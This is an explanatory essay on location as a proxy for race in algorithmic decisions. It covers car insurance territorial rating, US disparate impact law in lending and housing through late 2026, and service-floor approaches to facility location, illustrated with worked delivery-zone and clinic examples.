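Features can also reveal race in combination when none of them does so alone. Imagine a city with four equally populated quarters, where Black residents make up 90 percent of the northeast and southwest quarters and 10 percent of the other two. Half the people in the north are Black, and so are half the people in the south, the east and the west. Knowing only whether someone lives in the north or south, or only whether they live in the east or west, therefore doesn't help in guessing their race. Knowing both makes the guess 90 percent accurate.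 A programmer who checked each feature separately would miss this.

Machine learning makes such combinations easy to find, because an algorithm that has lost one useful feature will search for others that predict the same outcome. Hellman's 2020 paper describes a lender that stops using salary because discrimination in hiring has lowered Black applicants' pay. The lender uses credit history, health and marital status instead. Discrimination may have damaged all three, so the new model can compound the same injustice without using salary. Hellman concludes that an algorithm will avoid this only if somebody explicitly directs it to search for features that predict repayment with a smaller effect on disadvantaged groups.

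*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) proves that deleting a proxy is enough if the proxy has no causal influence on the remaining features. For example, a lender could safely delete applicants' names if names had no effect on anything else in their files. A delivery zone doesn't meet this condition because it affects distance, driving time, order density and cost.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that if the outcome itself differs between groups, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the difference. Residents of E and F order less than residents of A to D, so a good forecast of orders will predict this whatever data it uses.

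Removing location can also destroy useful information. *Spatial Fairness* gives the example of local crime rates, which a mortgage lender may have a legitimate reason to consider. Without addresses, a firm would also find it much harder to notice that it was leaving out a neighborhood.

### A service that has to know where people live

Some services cannot operate without location data. A lender can at least decide on a loan without knowing the applicant's address, but a delivery firm needs addresses to plan its routes. Flynn, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness in Space-Time*, make a similar point about bike-share stations, which have to be within cycling distance of one another, and 5G cells, which have to be close together to provide coverage.

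Suppose the city still let drivers use addresses to find customers but barred the firm from using location, or anything that varies with it, to decide who may order. The firm would have to treat the six zones as one. Delivery would cost an average of $3.47 per order, less than the $3.90 the firm earns, so it would serve everybody and make $910 a day.

This version of removal succeeds because it takes away everything that distinguishes one zone from another, including cost. The firm can then only serve everyone or no one, and it might choose no one. If it earned only $3.45 per order, serving the whole city would lose $35 a day, and it would do better to close. A firm that could choose its zones would keep serving A, B and C.

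### Limits on location in car insurance

Car insurance is a better test of removing location than delivery is, because an insurer can price a policy without knowing the driver's address. Most American insurers still base premiums partly on where the driver keeps the car, a practice called territorial rating. In 1940 Thurgood Marshall, later the first Black Supreme Court justice, complained after the insurer Travelers turned him down. The company told him it had done so because he lived in a "congested area", Harlem, and not because of his race.

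Consumerist's *Some Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* (2017) reported on a 2015 Consumer Federation of America study, which found that a good driver in a mainly Black neighborhood was likely to pay 70 percent more for car insurance than a similar driver in a white one, even after accounting for income and population density. Insurers replied that accidents cost more in those neighborhoods.

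ProPublica and Consumer Reports checked this in 2017 using data on how much insurers had paid out in each ZIP code, which only four states could supply. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes how the journalists collected quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry. They then compared her premiums in minority ZIP codes with her premiums in other ZIP codes where insurers had paid out similar amounts per car.

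| Place | Insurers charging at least 10 percent more in minority ZIP codes of similar risk |
|---|---|
| Illinois | 33 of 34 |
| Missouri | 21 of 25 |
| Texas | 9 of 18 |
| California | 8 of 21 |
| Within Chicago | 8 of 34 |

In Illinois the gap appeared at every level of risk, and in the other three states only in the riskiest ZIP codes.

The California Department of Insurance rejected the findings because a company's own losses in a ZIP code may differ from the industry average. The objection is fair, since the journalists lacked company-level losses for most insurers, but they did find Nationwide's in a public filing. When they used those losses instead of the industry average, the gap at Nationwide's Allied subsidiary grew from 14 percent to 21 percent. One company's results cannot settle the matter, and ProPublica acknowledges that its models fit the premiums poorly, which makes the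 averages imprecise. Earlier research was also divided. A 1998 study of Missouri by researchers at the University of South Carolina found no evidence of racial discrimination, though it did not examine individual companies.

California limits the use of location without banning it. Insurers there must give location less weight than a person's driving record and may use it only through two factors: how often people in an area make claims and how much those claims cost. Of the four states, California had the smallest share of insurers with large gaps. This is encouraging, but the states differ in too many other ways for it to prove that the rule works.

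The gaps that remain in California may come partly from how insurers draw boundaries. State rules require a minimum amount of claims data before an insurer can rate a ZIP code separately. Insurers may group ZIP codes that fall short, and several use clustering software to choose the groups. These ZIP codes are often rural and whiter, and ProPublica found that insurers often assigned the groups a lower risk than the state's data warranted. The companies with the largest gaps all disclosed that they used this method. A rule about how much weight insurers give location may therefore achieve little if they can define the locations themselves.

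Chicago comes closer to removing location. Since 1972, Illinois law has required each insurer to charge the same price for bodily injury coverage everywhere in the city. The price of property damage coverage, which drivers must also buy, can still vary. There are far fewer large gaps within Chicago, which suggests that the law helps, but premiums may vary less across a city's ZIP codes than across a whole state's for other reasons. The law also doesn't stop insurers from charging more in Chicago than in its suburbs.

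Two Chicago neighborhoods show both the appeal of removing location and a problem with it. From 2012 to 2014, insurers paid out about $172 per car each year in one ZIP code in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority area, and $216 in a largely white part of Lake View. Yet Geico quoted the same safe driver $409 a year in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View. If Geico followed the 1972 law, the whole difference came from property damage coverage, so extending the single price to that coverage would have closed the gap. But because insurers paid out less per car in East Garfield Park, its drivers would have paid even less if Geico had kept using location and used it accurately.

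After the 2017 investigation, Illinois State Senator Jacqueline Collins proposed banning ZIP codes from insurance pricing, but the bill did not pass. *Spatial Fairness* reports that State Representative Will Guzzardi introduced a broader bill in 2023 that would have ended the use of ZIP codes and other factors unrelated to driving. The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* (2024) reports that Michigan's highest premiums are in the neighborhoods with the most Black residents, and that a growing number of critics say that, rather than delete data, insurers should use statistical methods that explicitly account for race. To do that, an insurer would need data on race, or at least an estimate of it.

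## The case for judging a rule by its effects: fair lending law

Deleting location from a system's data rarely helps, because other data carries the same information. American fair lending law has instead judged a lender's rule by how each group fares under it. If Black applicants do much worse than white applicants under a rule that never mentions race, the lender may have to justify the rule, and to replace it if another would do the same job with a smaller gap. Lawyers call unjustified harm of this kind disparate impact, whether or not anyone intended it, and in lending they also call the test for it the effects test.

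Federal agencies accepted this approach for almost five decades, under presidents of both parties, but they have been abandoning it since April 2025. A lender's duties now depend on the type of loan, the state, and several pending lawsuits.

### Two laws that borrowed from a hiring case

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent someone a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race, color, religion or national origin. Congress later added sex, disability and having children to the list. A separate section covers mortgages and other real estate transactions.

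The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers every kind of credit, including car loans, credit cards and business loans. Congress first aimed it at discrimination against women and later extended it to discrimination based on race, age, religion and other characteristics, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. Lenders must also follow Regulation B, the detailed rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement the act.

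Both effects tests descend from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 employment case. Justice Anthony Kennedy summarized the case in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), usually known as *Inclusive Communities*. Duke Power required its manual laborers to have a high school diploma and pass two intelligence tests. The workers did not contest a lower court's finding that the company had no racial motive, but they won because the company couldn't show that diplomas or test scores were related to the work.

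### The three steps, applied to six zones

In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) arranged the test for housing into three steps:

1. The challenger shows that a practice causes a gap between groups.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate interest.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that another practice could serve that interest with a smaller gap. Lawyers call this other practice a less discriminatory alternative.

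Neither law covers parcel delivery, but suppose a similar one did, and a resident of zone E sued the six-zone firm.

The practice is easy to identify, since the firm refuses to serve any zone where it would lose money. The firm reaches 26 percent of Black residents and 92 percent of everyone else. If it served the whole city, the gap would disappear. Duke Power had to justify requiring a diploma even though it didn't decide who had finished high school. By the same reasoning, the firm would have to justify its practice even though it didn't decide where Black residents live.

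At the second step, the firm has to state the purpose of its rule. The software's objective is to maximize daily earnings, but a manager under oath might say the firm needs only a reasonable return for its owners. The answer largely decides the third step. No other plan earns as much as $995, so there is no alternative if the firm needs every dollar, but there are several if a reasonable return is enough.

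| Zones served | Daily earnings | Earnings given up | Black residents reached | Other residents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | $995 | None | 26% | 92% |
| A to E | $970 | 2.5% | 61% | 97% |
| A to D, and F | $935 | 6.0% | 65% | 95% |
| A to F | $910 | 8.5% | 100% | 100% |

Let P be what the firm earns now and Q what it would earn under a proposed replacement. The replacement qualifies if it has a smaller gap and

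Q ≥ (1 − t) × P,

where t is the share of earnings that a court is willing to make the firm give up. At t = 0 nothing qualifies. Adding zone E qualifies once t reaches about 2.5 percent.

The law has never set a value for t, and official wordings differ. Under HUD's rule, it is enough that another practice "could" serve the defendant's interest. Under the old official commentary on Regulation B, a lender could keep its practice unless less harmful means could reasonably meet its need "as well". The firm might successfully defend its last $25 under the second wording but not under the first. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Inclusive Communities*, complained about this vagueness and asked how fully a practice must meet an interest before it counts as necessary.

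Even with t undefined, the test prompts a search that the software's users never made. Six zones allow 2^6 = 64 possible plans. The optimizer returned the best one, and nobody saw that the second-best plan, only $25 behind, would reach more than twice as many Black residents. A firm that expects to face the third step has a reason to ask for the next-best plans and to write down what it needs in words that an outsider can dispute. It may do both before anyone sues.

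Much then depends on who has to search for a better plan. HUD's rule puts the burden on the challenger, although the firm holds the cost figures. A resident of E could compare the service map with the census, but couldn't know that E loses only $25 a day. If the burden were on the firm, it would have to prove that no better plan exists. It could check all 64 plans here, but 200 ZIP codes would allow about 1.6 × 10^60. Requiring the firm to make a reasonable search and keep a record of it would probably be fairer than either approach.

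### How Texas distributed its housing tax credits

*Inclusive Communities* was a dispute about an allocation system. The federal government provides tax credits for low-income housing, and state agencies distribute them to developers. In Texas, the Department of Housing and Community Affairs ranks applications by points, giving priority to criteria in state law such as a project's financial feasibility and its tenants' incomes. Federal law also gives preference to projects in low-income areas.

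The location of these buildings matters to families who pay rent with federal housing vouchers, because a development that receives the credits can't turn tenants away for using a voucher. The Inclusive Communities Project, a Texas nonprofit, helped such families, most of them Black, find homes in mainly white suburbs of Dallas. It sued the department in 2008.

The nonprofit's case rested on the department's record from 1999 to 2008. The department had approved credits for 49.7 percent of the proposed non-elderly units in areas where fewer than 10 percent of residents were white, and for 37.4 percent in areas where at least 90 percent were. In the city of Dallas, 92 percent of the units were in census tracts where fewer than half of residents were white. According to the nonprofit, the department had once given extra points to developments in white areas. It stopped after 1994, though it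 could have continued.

Judge Sidney Fitzwater ruled for the nonprofit in 2012. He assumed the department's aims were legitimate but required it to prove that it could not have achieved them in a less discriminatory way, which it failed to do. The court then ordered new scoring criteria, including points for neighborhoods with good schools and a ban on sites near hazards such as landfills. An appeals court, applying HUD's new rule, held that Fitzwater had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. The Supreme Court took up the more basic question of whether the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims at all.

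The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows claims based on a policy's discriminatory effects, but Kennedy's opinion set strict limits. A challenger can't rely on a statistical imbalance alone and has to identify a policy that caused it. A single decision about where to put a building may not count as a policy. Defendants must be able to explain their reasons, since the law targets only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". A court that finds a violation should focus on ending the offending practice and try to use race-neutral means. Kennedy also doubted the claim in this case, because building in a struggling city neighborhood and building in a suburb can both be reasonable uses of a tax credit.

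Those limits decided the case when it returned to Fitzwater. In *Inclusive Communities Project Inc v. Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed the claim at the first step, even though the department had approved 41 percent of applications for competitively awarded credits in minority areas and only 21 percent in white areas.

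The nonprofit blamed the department's discretion to depart from the points ranking. Fitzwater held that discretion in general was too vague to be a policy, and that the nonprofit hadn't shown what would have happened without it. In 1999 the department funded a 100-unit project in Dallas that had scored 92 points, instead of the top scorer, a 160-unit project with 95. Both were in mostly minority areas, so following the points strictly would have put more units in such areas. The nonprofit also hadn't ruled out other causes, such as zoning, the federal preference for low-income areas and developers' own choices. It did not dispute the department's statement that no developer had applied to build in a mainly white part of the city since 1995.

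Fitzwater's treatment of the missing bonus points matters most for systems that leave something out. A challenger must identify a policy that caused the gap, and the absence of a policy doesn't count, so the department's failure to reward desegregation was not a violation. The court also couldn't order such a reward as a remedy, because that would add a requirement instead of removing a barrier. On this reasoning, a harmful rule is much easier to challenge under the effects test than a missing one.

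That is a serious weakness, although a challenger can often describe an omission as a rule. The delivery firm has no rule about zone E, but it does have a rule against serving zones where an order costs more than $3.90. Software also makes the cause easier to prove. Nobody could rerun a decade of Texas funding decisions without the discretion, but anyone with access to the firm's software and data could change the threshold and compare the two maps.

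Challenging a specific rule doesn't guarantee success. Justia's *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019) summarizes a later suit by the same nonprofit against the owners and managers of apartment complexes around Dallas that refused vouchers. The policy was specific, but the appeals court upheld the dismissal because the complaint did not allege strong enough causation. The court also read the 2015 ruling in *Inclusive Communities* as stricter than HUD's rule. Advocates still valued that ruling. Texas Housers' *Fair housing case produces lasting changes for Texas and nation* (2016) called it perhaps the greatest fair housing victory since 1968, a month after Fitzwater had dismissed the underlying claim.

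### Redlining cases without a red line

A lender can exclude a neighborhood without rejecting any applications from it. If the lender has no branches there, sends no loan officers and does not advertise there, few residents will apply, and the lender's record of approvals and denials will look normal. Redlining cases therefore rely heavily on evidence of what the lender did before anyone applied.

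The conduct NCLC describes can include keeping branches and loan officers out of communities of color, aiming advertising at other people, hiring only white staff to take applications, and sending some customers to a different office or asking them for extra documents. Investigators also count applications and usually compare the count with those of other lenders in the same market. Suppose a bank gets 2 percent of its mortgage applications from mostly Black neighborhoods while similar banks get 12 percent. The other banks' figures make it hard to argue that nobody there wants a mortgage, but they don't explain why this bank gets so few applications.

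A bank that chose its branch sites purely by expected profit could end up with such a record without meaning to avoid anyone. The shortage of applicants from the neighborhood would seem to confirm that a branch there wasn't worth opening, just as the shortage of orders did in zone E. Under the effects test, the bank would have to defend its way of choosing sites and answer proposals for a cheaper way to reach the neighborhood. Under a test of intent, the challenger would have to show that the bank stayed away because of who lived there. Branch maps and advertising can also help prove intent, so redlining cases can survive without the effects test, except those against a bank that had a commercial reason and no racial one.

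In April 2026 the CFPB also narrowed a part of Regulation B that challengers had used in redlining cases. The old rule barred lenders from discouraging applicants on the basis of race or another protected characteristic, and the official commentary extended it to "acts or practices". The new rule covers only statements and images, not acts such as leaving a neighborhood without a branch. It applies only if the lender knows or should know that the statement or image would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms. NCLC expects the change to increase redlining. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, advice to lenders from the law firm Husch Blackwell, notes that they can now more safely market credit to a particular group, such as women.

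Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, and banks keep their separate obligations under the Community Reinvestment Act. People seeking car or small-business loans have lost more, because they must rely on state law, prove intent, or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the statute.

### What the statutes' wording allows

Opponents of the effects test begin with the text of the Fair Housing Act. A person violates it only by acting "because of" race, and Alito argued that in ordinary English this means race was a reason for the action. On the day the Court heard the case, the phrase "because of" appeared in 14 *Washington Post* print articles, and in every one it linked an action to its reason. The act also makes it a crime to interfere willfully with people's housing "because of" their race, and nobody thinks a court could convict someone of that crime without proof of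 motive.

Kennedy replied that "otherwise make unavailable" describes a result, and that the hiring law in *Griggs* also contained the words "because of". He also noted that nine federal appeals courts had accepted disparate impact claims under the act by 1988. When Congress amended the act that year, it kept the key words and added exemptions, including one that lets landlords reject people convicted of making or distributing illegal drugs. A landlord who does so isn't acting because of race, so Kennedy argued that the exemption would have been pointless unless a neutral rule could violate the act. Alito answered that exempting some conduct doesn't create liability for the rest.

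Kennedy's argument from history is his better one, especially for lending, because the section on real estate transactions doesn't contain the phrase about making a home unavailable. As Alito pointed out, that section's wording closely matches part of an age discrimination law that the Court had already read as requiring intent.

The objection is even stronger against the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics and has no phrase about results. The CFPB relied on that difference in its April 2026 rule, and Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply. Since 1977, the test had rested on congressional committee reports that endorsed it. NCLC replies that Congress amended the act several times over those decades without curtailing the test. According to Husch Blackwell, appeals courts haven't settled the question.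 One assumed, without deciding, that claims based on the effects test were available, while another noted the missing phrase and expressed no opinion.

These arguments concern what Congress has enacted, not whether lenders *should* be held responsible for the effects of their rules. A legislature can settle the legal question by writing a clearer statute, as Maryland did in May 2026 when it added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law.

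### Where the law stands in December 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued on April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president can't repeal a statute by executive order but can change what agencies enforce. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that HUD announced in September 2025 that it would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination. In December the Justice Department rescinded the disparate impact provisions in its regulations.

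HUD (2026) proposed deleting its three-step rule in January. It argued that courts should work out the details of disparate impact claims, since they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. It did not dispute the Supreme Court's holding that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims. Comments on the proposal closed in February, and HUD does not appear to have finalized it. If HUD finalizes it, the claims will survive, but Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, expects courts in different parts of the country to apply different tests. That would make cases slower and more expensive, which matters most to tenants and buyers who can't afford a lawyer.

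| Law | What it covers | Disparate impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | Homes and mortgages | Courts allow them; HUD proposes to delete its rule |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All credit | Regulation B rejects them; two suits challenge the change |
| New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination | Jobs, housing, home lending, contracting and public accommodations | A 2025 state rule allows them; mortgage lenders are suing |

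The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs challenged the new Regulation B in a Washington court on May 27, 2026. Public Citizen's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB* identifies two of the plaintiffs as fair lending compliance firms, which presumably have a commercial interest in keeping the old rule. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the new rule, so it took effect on July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. It predicts an appeal whoever wins and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

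The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit, in Massachusetts, on October 29. The suit also challenges the narrower rule on discouragement (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The plaintiffs' side argues that the old rule stopped lenders from deliberately keeping branches and marketing out of Black communities.

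States have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and health care (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A national lender therefore can't safely stop testing its rules for racial gaps, even for loans where Regulation B no longer gives it a reason to test.

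### The fear of racial balancing

Justice Clarence Thomas, who also dissented in *Inclusive Communities*, attacked the assumption that a gap between groups is suspicious. He argued that groups differ in many ways nobody planned, and noted that for about 25 years more than 70 percent of National Basketball Association players had been Black. A presumption that such differences come from discrimination would therefore often be wrong. Thomas also argued that if disparate impact law is used to correct them even where nobody discriminated, it amounts to racial balancing, which the Constitution forbids the government to do.

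The three steps answer part of this objection because they don't require equal results. A defendant with a good reason and no workable alternative may keep both its rule and the gap. Suppose a court decided that the delivery firm could afford to give up 2.5 percent of its earnings but no more. The firm would add E and could lawfully keep leaving out F. Its coverage would still differ by 36 percentage points between Black residents and everyone else.

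But a firm may not trust a court to apply the steps that way. Lawsuits are expensive even for defendants who win, and the surest way to avoid one is to have no gap. Kennedy demanded strong proof of causation partly because he worried that defendants would otherwise adopt quotas.

The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, makes the same argument against New Jersey, which adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025. The association sued to block the rule on September 3, 2026, and *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) summarizes its complaint. The association says a challenger can rely on national, state or census figures instead of figures on a lender's own applicants, and doesn't have to show that the gap is large. In housing and home lending, the business must then prove that it had no less discriminatory alternative.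 The association argues that the safest response is to take race into account in lending decisions, which federal law prohibits.

If the association describes the rule correctly, its parts are more worrying together than any one is alone, because a small gap in census data would be enough to make a lender prove a negative. The state could remove much of the pressure on lenders by requiring a substantial gap among people who could plausibly have applied, and it could still make lenders search for alternatives. No court had ruled on the association's claims when Romero reported them.

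Dissenters in *Inclusive Communities* also warned that the test can obstruct efforts to help the poor. Alito's main example was St. Paul, Minnesota, which enforced its housing code against landlords whose buildings had rats, broken heating and missing locks. The repairs raised rents, which hurt minority tenants disproportionately, and an appeals court allowed a disparate impact claim against the city. Thomas cited Houston's housing authority, which had more than 43,000 families on its waiting lists, most of them Black. The authority said state and federal agencies refused to approve six of its eight proposed developments over two years because they feared disparate impact suits.

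In the Texas case, Alito saw no way for the department to avoid the risk of being sued. One party wanted more credits for the suburbs, and another wanted them for poor city neighborhoods. Because the department had a fixed number to give out, either group might have grounds to sue, and splitting the credits might lead both to sue.

Kennedy replied that most appeals courts had allowed these claims for decades without dire consequences, and that the St. Paul ruling came before the Court had set out its limits. Neither side offered more than examples. Still, the Texas problem shows that the effects test works well only when people agree about what counts as a benefit. Few people would deny that residents of zone E are better off if they can order a parcel. But reasonable people disagree about whether a new apartment building does more good in a poor neighborhood or a rich one, and counting units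 by race won't settle that disagreement.

### When the remedy depends on place

Critics also object to how a firm may respond after a challenger wins. If the delivery firm adds zone E because most residents there are Black, it has used an address as a stand-in for race, which is what people accuse redliners of doing.

The Justice Department addressed proxies for protected characteristics in guidance for recipients of federal funds dated July 30, 2025. Thompson Grants' *DOJ Memo Defines Federal Stance On Unlawful Discrimination* lists "geographic targeting" among its examples of neutral criteria that can act as proxies. The department considers using such criteria unlawful if someone designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on protected characteristics. Debevoise's *Key Takeaways* (2025) notes that the guidance isn't binding. The new official commentary on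 Regulation B has very similar language on proxies, and it matters more to lenders because it accompanies a regulation they have to follow.

Under both texts, whether a firm may use location depends on its purpose, which leads to an awkward result. A firm that leaves out zone E to save $25 a day, knowing who lives there, hasn't acted because of race and so passes the test, but it may fail if it spends the $25 to reach E's Black residents. Thomas would see no inconsistency, because on that view sorting people by race is suspect even when the motive is good.

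Neutral zone boundaries don't answer this objection, because the third step of the effects test compares plans by their racial effects, and the firm would choose the plan with E partly for the 61 percent in the table. But Kennedy distinguished being aware of race from classifying people by it. He said housing authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools, and he had earlier said that school boards may choose sites for new schools and draw attendance zones with a general recognition of local demographics. Adding zone E seems closer to choosing a school site than to setting a quota. It would serve the 2,000 residents of E who aren't Black on the same terms as the 8,000 who are, and nobody in A to D would lose service.

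The defense is weaker when the supply is fixed, since a tax credit given to one neighborhood can't go to another. That may help explain why the courts were cautious in Texas. Fitzwater's 2012 order used neighborhood features with no explicit link to race, such as good schools and nearby landfills, and the Supreme Court noted without criticism that the order contained no racial targets. In 2016 Fitzwater treated extra points for desegregation as constitutionally suspect. In the same opinion, he declined to bar credits for blighted or high-crime areas because the nonprofit had not proved that approving projects there caused the racial gap.

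The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders set up special purpose credit programs for disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders could openly use race as a criterion in these programs until July 21, 2026, when a rule barred them from using race, color, national origin or sex this way. The rule leaves nonprofit and government programs largely unchanged. A bank that replaced the criterion "Black borrowers" with a list of ZIP codes chosen to reach the same people would risk a claim of intentional proxy discrimination.

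The CFPB accepts that lenders may still estimate their customers' demographics and monitor the results. A lender can therefore lawfully find out that it has a gap, but it takes some legal risk if it closes the gap by choosing places because of their racial makeup. The risk is much smaller with a general standard that doesn't single out any neighborhood, such as Amazon's promise to deliver to every ZIP code in its 27 cities.

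## The case for guaranteeing a minimum service everywhere

Amazon's promise to deliver to every ZIP code in its 27 cities was a service floor, a distributional constraint that guarantees every place or person a minimum level of service. Supporters of floors think that anyone who wants everybody served should write that into the specification and let the software find the cheapest plan that complies. A floor singles out no group, and a neighborhood without service doesn't have to prove why the firm left it out. Most of the difficulty is in setting the floor's level and paying for it.

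### Two clinics on one road

Researchers who study facility location work out where to put a limited number of sites, such as clinics or fire stations. Let S be the set of k sites that planners choose, w_i the number of people in town i, and d(i, S) the distance from town i to its nearest site. Three objectives are standard:

- Least total distance: minimize Σ w_i × d(i, S).
- Least worst distance: minimize the largest d(i, S).
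- Most people covered: maximize the sum of w_i over all towns with d(i, S) ≤ r, where r is a distance that planners consider acceptable.

Suppose a county has six towns along a straight road and enough money for two clinics, each of which must be in a town.

| Town | Mile marker | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | 0 | 10,000 |
| Nash | 3 | 1,000 |
| Oakley | 6 | 10,000 |
| Pine | 14 | 1,000 |
| Quarry | 19 | 1,000 |
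| Ridge | 24 | 2,000 |

Each objective picks a different pair of towns.

| Objective | Clinics | Average distance | Longest distance | Residents within 3 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total distance | Mill and Oakley | 2.4 miles | 18 miles | 21,000 |
| Least worst distance | Nash and Quarry | 3.0 miles | 5 miles | 22,000 |
| Most people within 3 miles | Nash and Ridge | 3.0 miles | 10 miles | 23,000 |

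The first objective puts both clinics in the big towns, because saving 10,000 people a short trip outweighs saving 2,000 people a long one. The third uses Nash to cover the three western towns and then adds the largest town left. How far Pine and Quarry are from a clinic doesn't affect the third objective, since both are beyond three miles.

A planner could keep the first objective but require every town to be within eight miles of a clinic. The pair Mill and Oakley would no longer qualify, and the best remaining pair would be Nash and Quarry. The average trip would be 0.6 miles longer, and the longest would fall from 18 miles to five. Five miles is the strictest limit two clinics can meet. A four-mile limit would require four clinics, because Pine, Quarry and Ridge are five miles apart and each would need its own.

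### Balance between groups, and distance relative to neighbors

The fair-coverage model of Asudeh and colleagues still maximizes the number of people covered, but constrains how coverage is divided among groups. The basic version requires p_i = p_j for every pair of groups, where p_i is the number of people covered in group i. A variant requires p_i / p_j = q_i / q_j, where q_i is group i's target share, such as its share of the population.

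In the six-zone delivery example, the variant would require 23 of every 60 people covered to be Black. No set of one to five zones has exactly that share, so the firm would have to serve all six zones or none. If it had vans for only four, it could only approximate that share. Zones A, C, D and F would cover 61 percent of Black residents and 70 percent of everyone else, compared with 26 and 92 percent under the original plan.

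Asudeh and colleagues also accept an approximate solution. For problems like the one with colored lines, their randomized method covers, on average, at least 63 percent as many lines as the best balanced choice, provided that a balanced choice exists and there are enough points. It keeps the ratio between any two colors within a constant factor, which may be looser than a planner would like. Good approximations are easier to find when each possible site covers only one group, as in a completely segregated city.

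Balance alone doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum. A plan that serves nobody is perfectly balanced.

Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019), in *A Center in Your Neighborhood*, propose a guarantee for each person instead. Suppose six people live on a line, two at mile 0, two at mile 1, and one very far away in each direction. With three sites to place, the standard objectives of minimizing the total distance or the longest distance both give each of the distant people a site and leave the four in the middle to share one. Jung and colleagues think crowded places deserve better service, partly because people in dense, low-income neighborhoods are less likely to have a car.

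Their standard is the neighborhood radius. If n people share k sites, each site serves n/k people on average. A person's neighborhood radius, NR(i), is the radius of the smallest circle around them that holds at least n/k people, including themselves. The unfairness of a plan is the worst ratio of actual distance to that radius:

α(S) = max over i of d(i, S) / NR(i)

Finding the plan with the lowest α is computationally hard, but a simple method always achieves α ≤ 2:

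1. Put a site at the person with the smallest neighborhood radius among those still on the list. Call this person s.
2. Remove from the list everyone whose distance from s is at most NR(i) + NR(s).
3. Repeat until the list is empty.

Any person i who was removed had a radius NR(i) at least as large as NR(s), because s had the smallest, so i is at most 2 × NR(i) from s. The method also uses at most k sites. Each later site was still on the list after step 2, so its circle can't overlap any earlier site's circle. Each circle holds at least n/k people, so there can be at most k circles.

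No method can guarantee everyone a site within less than twice their neighborhood radius on every kind of map. Jung and colleagues give an example with 12 people at the corners of three widely separated squares and four sites to share. At least one square gets no more than one site. Everyone's neighborhood radius is one side of a square, but the person diagonally opposite the site has to walk two sides to reach it. With straight-line distances, the same example rules out any guarantee below √2, or about 1.41, times the radius.

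On the county road, the method places only one clinic, in Nash, because even Ridge, 21 miles away, is within twice Ridge's neighborhood radius. The method may leave sites unused, so Jung and colleagues also search for the smallest multiple that k sites can meet. In tests on real addresses in Fairfax County, Virginia, and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, this version did better on their measure than standard methods and spread users more evenly across sites.

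Their guarantee is much weaker for remote places. Half the county is 12,500 people, and a circle around Ridge doesn't hold that many until it reaches Oakley, 18 miles away. The plan with clinics in Mill and Oakley therefore has an α of exactly 1, although Ridge's residents must travel 18 miles. A planner worried about Ridge needs a floor set in miles, though the neighborhood radius is useful for a crowded city neighborhood that lacks service.

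### The postal floor and its missing number

The Postal Service has the best-known service floor in the United States. Federal law requires it to provide "prompt, reliable, and efficient services to patrons in all areas", a duty known as the universal service obligation. It delivers to more than 167 million addresses six days a week. But that provision doesn't limit how many days a letter may take. The Postal Service sets its own delivery standards, and before a nationwide change it must ask its regulator, the Postal Regulatory Commission, for a nonbinding opinion.

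In October 2024 the Postal Service asked about a plan to reorganize its network around regional hubs. Trucks had been making separate trips to drop off mail at distant post offices and to collect it. Under the plan, according to the Postal Service's notice in the Federal Register (2025), the truck that drops off the day's mail at a post office more than 50 miles from its hub also picks up what customers handed in the day before. *U.S. Postal Service*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that afternoon collection ended at more than 24,000 post offices in April 2025.

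The Postal Regulatory Commission's January 2025 *Advisory Opinion* projected how the plan would change delivery standards between pairs of ZIP codes, broken down by where the mail started.

| Type of mail | Slower: rural | Slower: other | Faster: rural | Faster: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single letters and cards | 64.0% | 38.3% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Periodicals | 54.1% | 33.0% | 11.9% | 21.4% |
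| Package Services | 37.4% | 24.2% | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| Marketing Mail | 6.1% | 3.8% | 36.8% | 58.4% |

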